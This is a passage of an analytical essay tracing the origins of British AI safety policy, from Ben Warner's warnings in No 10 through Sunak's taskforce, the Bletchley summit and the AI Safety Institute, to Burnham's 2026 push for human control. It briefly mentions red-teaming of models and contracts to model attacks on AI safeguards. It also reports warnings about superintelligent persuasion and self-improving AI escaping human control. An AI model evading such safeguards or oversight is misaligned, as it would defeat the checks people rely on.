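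The strategy does not seem to have left the government well prepared. Dunn reports that after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, departments and units competed for money, staff and control of AI policy. One of Dunn's sources complained that the Office for AI "published nothing in 2023". If that is right, the office meant to assess long-term risk was not leading the government's response when ministers became interested in that risk.

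In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for what it first called the Foundation Model Taskforce. Matt Clifford, the entrepreneur whose newsletter had pointed out Cummings's OpenAI T-shirt in 2019, helped design it that spring. According to Time, it was meant to lead research on AI safety and was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Over the summer he decided to hold an international summit, and the three companies agreed to give the taskforce access to their models.

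The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable AI models. They also agreed to produce a joint report on the state of the science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release, though the agreement was not binding. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, with £100 million for that financial year and the next, and the government said it would maintain that level of funding until the end of the decade.

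### People who stayed close to government

If Warner's colleagues carried his argument forward, at least one of them would be expected to have helped make the 2023 decisions and to have said, then or later, that the idea came from Warner. No one is known to have said so, but a few people come close to being colleagues who helped make those decisions.

James Phillips, the former adviser, nearly connected his own team's concerns to the summit. In The Spectator he described the team's alarm at what AI researchers had told it, and began the next paragraph with "This is why" the taskforce was hosting a summit. He had just written that researchers realised they might be producing something very dangerous, so he probably meant that this danger, rather than worry in Johnson's No 10, led to Bletchley. He attributed the taskforce to "concern over the speed of progress" without saying whose concern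 it was, and he did not claim any part in the decision.

The staff of 10DS are a weaker link between the warnings and the 2023 taskforce and summit. Dunn names eight bodies and posts that were competing for influence over AI after ChatGPT, and 10DS is not among them. The list may be incomplete, but a unit that Warner had set up to prepare for AGI would have had an obvious claim to a role in AI policy.

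Henry de Zoete is a much better candidate. He was digital director of Vote Leave, Warner's old campaign, and had worked closely with Cummings there and at the Department for Education. He sat on the Cabinet Office board from 2020 to 2024, overlapping with Warner's time at No 10, according to Trendall (2026), *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. He later became Sunak's adviser on AI. Dunn dates his arrival in Downing Street to 2022, but Trendall and the UK government's official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, give 2023. In that role he led the British approach to AI, including the summit and the new institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

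De Zoete, a member of Cummings's old circle, ran the policy and may well have known Warner, but Dunn gives a different reason for his concern. De Zoete had worked in Silicon Valley with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. On arriving in No 10, he told Simon Case, then head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. He arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. There is no sign that he had heard something similar from Warner in 2020, though he might have, and chosen the more recent example because it would impress Case more.

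The science department paid Faculty, Warner's former employer, £487,325 for research on AI safety, according to Contracts Finder's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023). The department awarded the contract without a competition, citing "a unique capability Faculty have". The contract's title on Find a Tender, another official procurement site, includes the word "Taskforce". Part of the work was red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. According to the interview on Faculty's website, the company tested whether lone terrorists could use current models and whether the models would help people who wanted to cause mass destruction.

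The contract can't explain why the summit was held, because Sunak had already decided to hold it when the contract began. The contract ran from 5 September to 3 November 2023, the day after the summit closed. It shows that officials trusted Faculty, and they continued to do so. In October 2024 the institute awarded the company £298,630 to help it work out how people might attack the safeguards on AI systems, according to Contracts Finder's *Frontier AI Safeguards Threat Modelling Partnership* (2024). Faculty therefore had a commercial interest in the government's concern about AI, though this doesn't mean it created that concern.

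Marc Warner had a better chance to influence the policy before the contract began. He sat on the AI Council, was close to people in the taskforce and, according to The Ditchley Foundation's *Dr Marc Warner*, attended the summit. If either brother helped shape what the government did in 2023, the evidence points to Marc, who had formed his own views on AGI and had his own access to officials.

### Documents

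Warner's warnings could have reached later officials through a paper he wrote in 2020 or 2021, even if nobody who knew him passed them on. If so, those officials should have cited the paper or reused its wording, but no such paper is known.

The National AI Strategy is the most likely place to find Warner's influence. The AI Council published its roadmap while he was still in No 10, so early work on the strategy may have overlapped with his last months there, and he could have seen a draft. A freedom of information request for the drafts might be worthwhile. A copy with his comments beside the passage on AGI would be the best evidence, though it wouldn't show whether the passage had any effect on Sunak two years later.

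In theory, the warnings could also have influenced policy through Phillips. He co-wrote *A New National Purpose*, a report on science and technology that Tony Blair and William Hague published in February 2023, as the Research on Research Institute notes. He also co-wrote the sequel on AI that June. In its foreword, available on Hague's website, Blair and Hague wrote that the sequel described what Britain must do to lead in the "safe and successful development" of AI. The government had already announced the taskforce by then, so the June report cannot have inspired it, though it may have strengthened the case for a permanent institute. But Phillips had formed his views by talking to researchers, and there is no reason to treat what he wrote in 2023 as a restatement of Warner's argument.

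### Direct contact with Sunak

Warner talked to Sunak, mostly in short exchanges, and Sunak controlled government spending as chancellor. If Warner had persuaded him that AGI was near, the Treasury might have funded some research into the danger in 2020 or 2021, or Sunak might have recalled the conversation once the subject became popular. Neither is known to have happened. A passing remark could still have made Sunak more receptive later, but this is nearly impossible to test.

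Cummings had a better opportunity in 2022, when he made AI a condition of working for Sunak. On 31 December 2023 the Times reported "secret meetings" between the two men. Cummings responded in a statement the following month, saying they had discussed his possible return to Downing Street to deal with the "deep state and technology". Sunak did not bring him back, but he put £100 million into AI safety within months of the 2022 discussion.

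The timing fits, but neither man is known to have said that the conversation led to the taskforce, though Cummings would have good reason to say so. Even if Cummings did influence Sunak, that would not show that he was passing on something he had learned from Warner rather than the concern he had already expressed in 2019.

### Why Sunak acted in 2023

Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, gave MPs a full explanation of it on 8 November 2023, six days after it ended. The transcript is the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He began by saying that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million. He expected OpenAI and its rivals to release models in 2024 that had received between ten and a hundred times that investment. More spending generally made models more capable,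 he said, but even their makers could not predict what a particular model would be able to do.

Clifford said Sunak had concluded that the world was in "the calm before the storm". The companies would by default make the new models available to almost anyone, including people who might use them to plan a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Clifford also mentioned the more catastrophic risk of handing ever more of society's processes to AI, and whether systems would do what their users intended. He counted bias and election interference as safety issues too. He did not use the term AGI in this explanation.

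Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology, told the same hearing that the government wanted its own institute because companies were rushing to sell the models they were testing, and ministers did not want them "marking their own homework". Mian also thought the case for public money was strong because the science of testing was so new. Clifford added that private companies could not test properly for dangers to national security because they did not know enough about the worst threats.

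These reasons depend on products and budgets that did not exist in 2020, so hardly anyone could have given them then. This is the best evidence against a large role for Warner. Neither Clifford nor Mian traced the summit to an earlier warning in No 10, but that is much weaker evidence. The MPs wanted to know what the policy was for, and the two witnesses could explain that without mentioning Johnson's advisers.

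Sunak credits the companies. He told a news agency in 2026 that the heads of the AI laboratories had said their systems' abilities were accelerating, and that the pace "was surprising even to them" (News Times, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). They told him this in May 2023, when Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Sunak and his officials in the cabinet room (Perrigo, *Ground zero for AI safety*, 2025). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which carries the same agency story, says the institute originated at that meeting.

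The meeting can't fully explain the institute, because a month earlier the government had already announced the taskforce from which the institute grew. The meeting better explains the summit. Sunak is also no longer a disinterested witness. In 2025 he sought approval from ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' new jobs, for a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic (ACOBA, *Business appointment application*, 2025).

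But Sunak had heard from the industry before May. According to Dunn, Altman met him in early 2023 and played him a convincing fake of his own voice. Hassabis also briefed him that year on whether AI threatened human existence, though Dunn does not give the month. Shortly after ChatGPT came out, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, about superintelligence, and especially about its ability to persuade people. Hinton reportedly said that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol "just from tweeting", and asked what a superintelligence might get people to do.

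Visitors like these could tell Sunak what AI researchers feared, so he did not need to hear it from a former adviser. At the end of May, the heads of the main laboratories signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risk of nuclear war. The statement came too late to explain the taskforce, but it appeared just before Sunak announced the summit and must have made a meeting about catastrophic risk easier to defend. A paper in which 23 scientists warned of extinction appeared in the week before the summit, long after the invitations had gone out.

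Sunak also had political reasons, which did not depend on anyone believing that AGI was close. He wanted Britain to lead on AI, and Dunn argues that a country without leading models of its own could do little except bring others together. The Institute for Government judged in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Sunak's ambition.

The United States also acted on AI safety in 2023, although its officials had not heard from Ben Warner. The White House obtained safety commitments from seven AI companies, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the government announced its own safety institute. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were evidently enough to prompt this, and they would probably have led the British government to act without Warner's warnings.

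The new models do not explain so well why Britain moved as early as it did and concentrated on safety. The government could have acted differently, and a former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that it was "putting people off AI". Clifford, Hogarth and de Zoete probably account for much of its approach, since they knew the industry and could get things done quickly. Clifford also chaired ARIA, the research agency that Johnson's government had planned while Warner was advising it, but this is only a weak link to Warner. Cummings's time in No 10 may have helped in 2023 by bringing people who understood technology closer to government. Warner was part of that effort and could have contributed to it without ever mentioning AGI.

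### The priority in late 2026

Labour kept Sunak's institute after taking power in 2024. In February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth, still the chair, insisted that the institute had focused on security from the start, though Fortune (2025) pointed out that it had also studied AI's effects on society. Keir Starmer gave the institute more resources, but his main interest was in using AI to raise productivity. Early in 2026 The Spectator Australia quoted a critic as saying that a government that really expected AGI "would be treating it like a national emergency".

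The government has since come closer to doing that. In July 2026 it set up a new AI Taskforce for the prime minister under Patrick Vallance, who had been chief scientific adviser when Warner was in No 10. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* still described the taskforce's purpose largely as growth and better public services. Andy Burnham went much further on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called this "a dangerous tipping point".

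Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". Under the compact, people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check their work. The latest Budget included another £500 million, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), but this also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Control of advanced AI now has money, an institute and the prime minister's attention, which makes it a national priority in a way it was not in 2020.

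Burnham said he had reached his view after talking to the institute and the heads of AI laboratories over the previous few days. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis that weekend, three and a half years after they met Sunak. At his request, the institute published its advice, the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the institute told him current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Henry de Zoete was one of the two directors who signed the letter.
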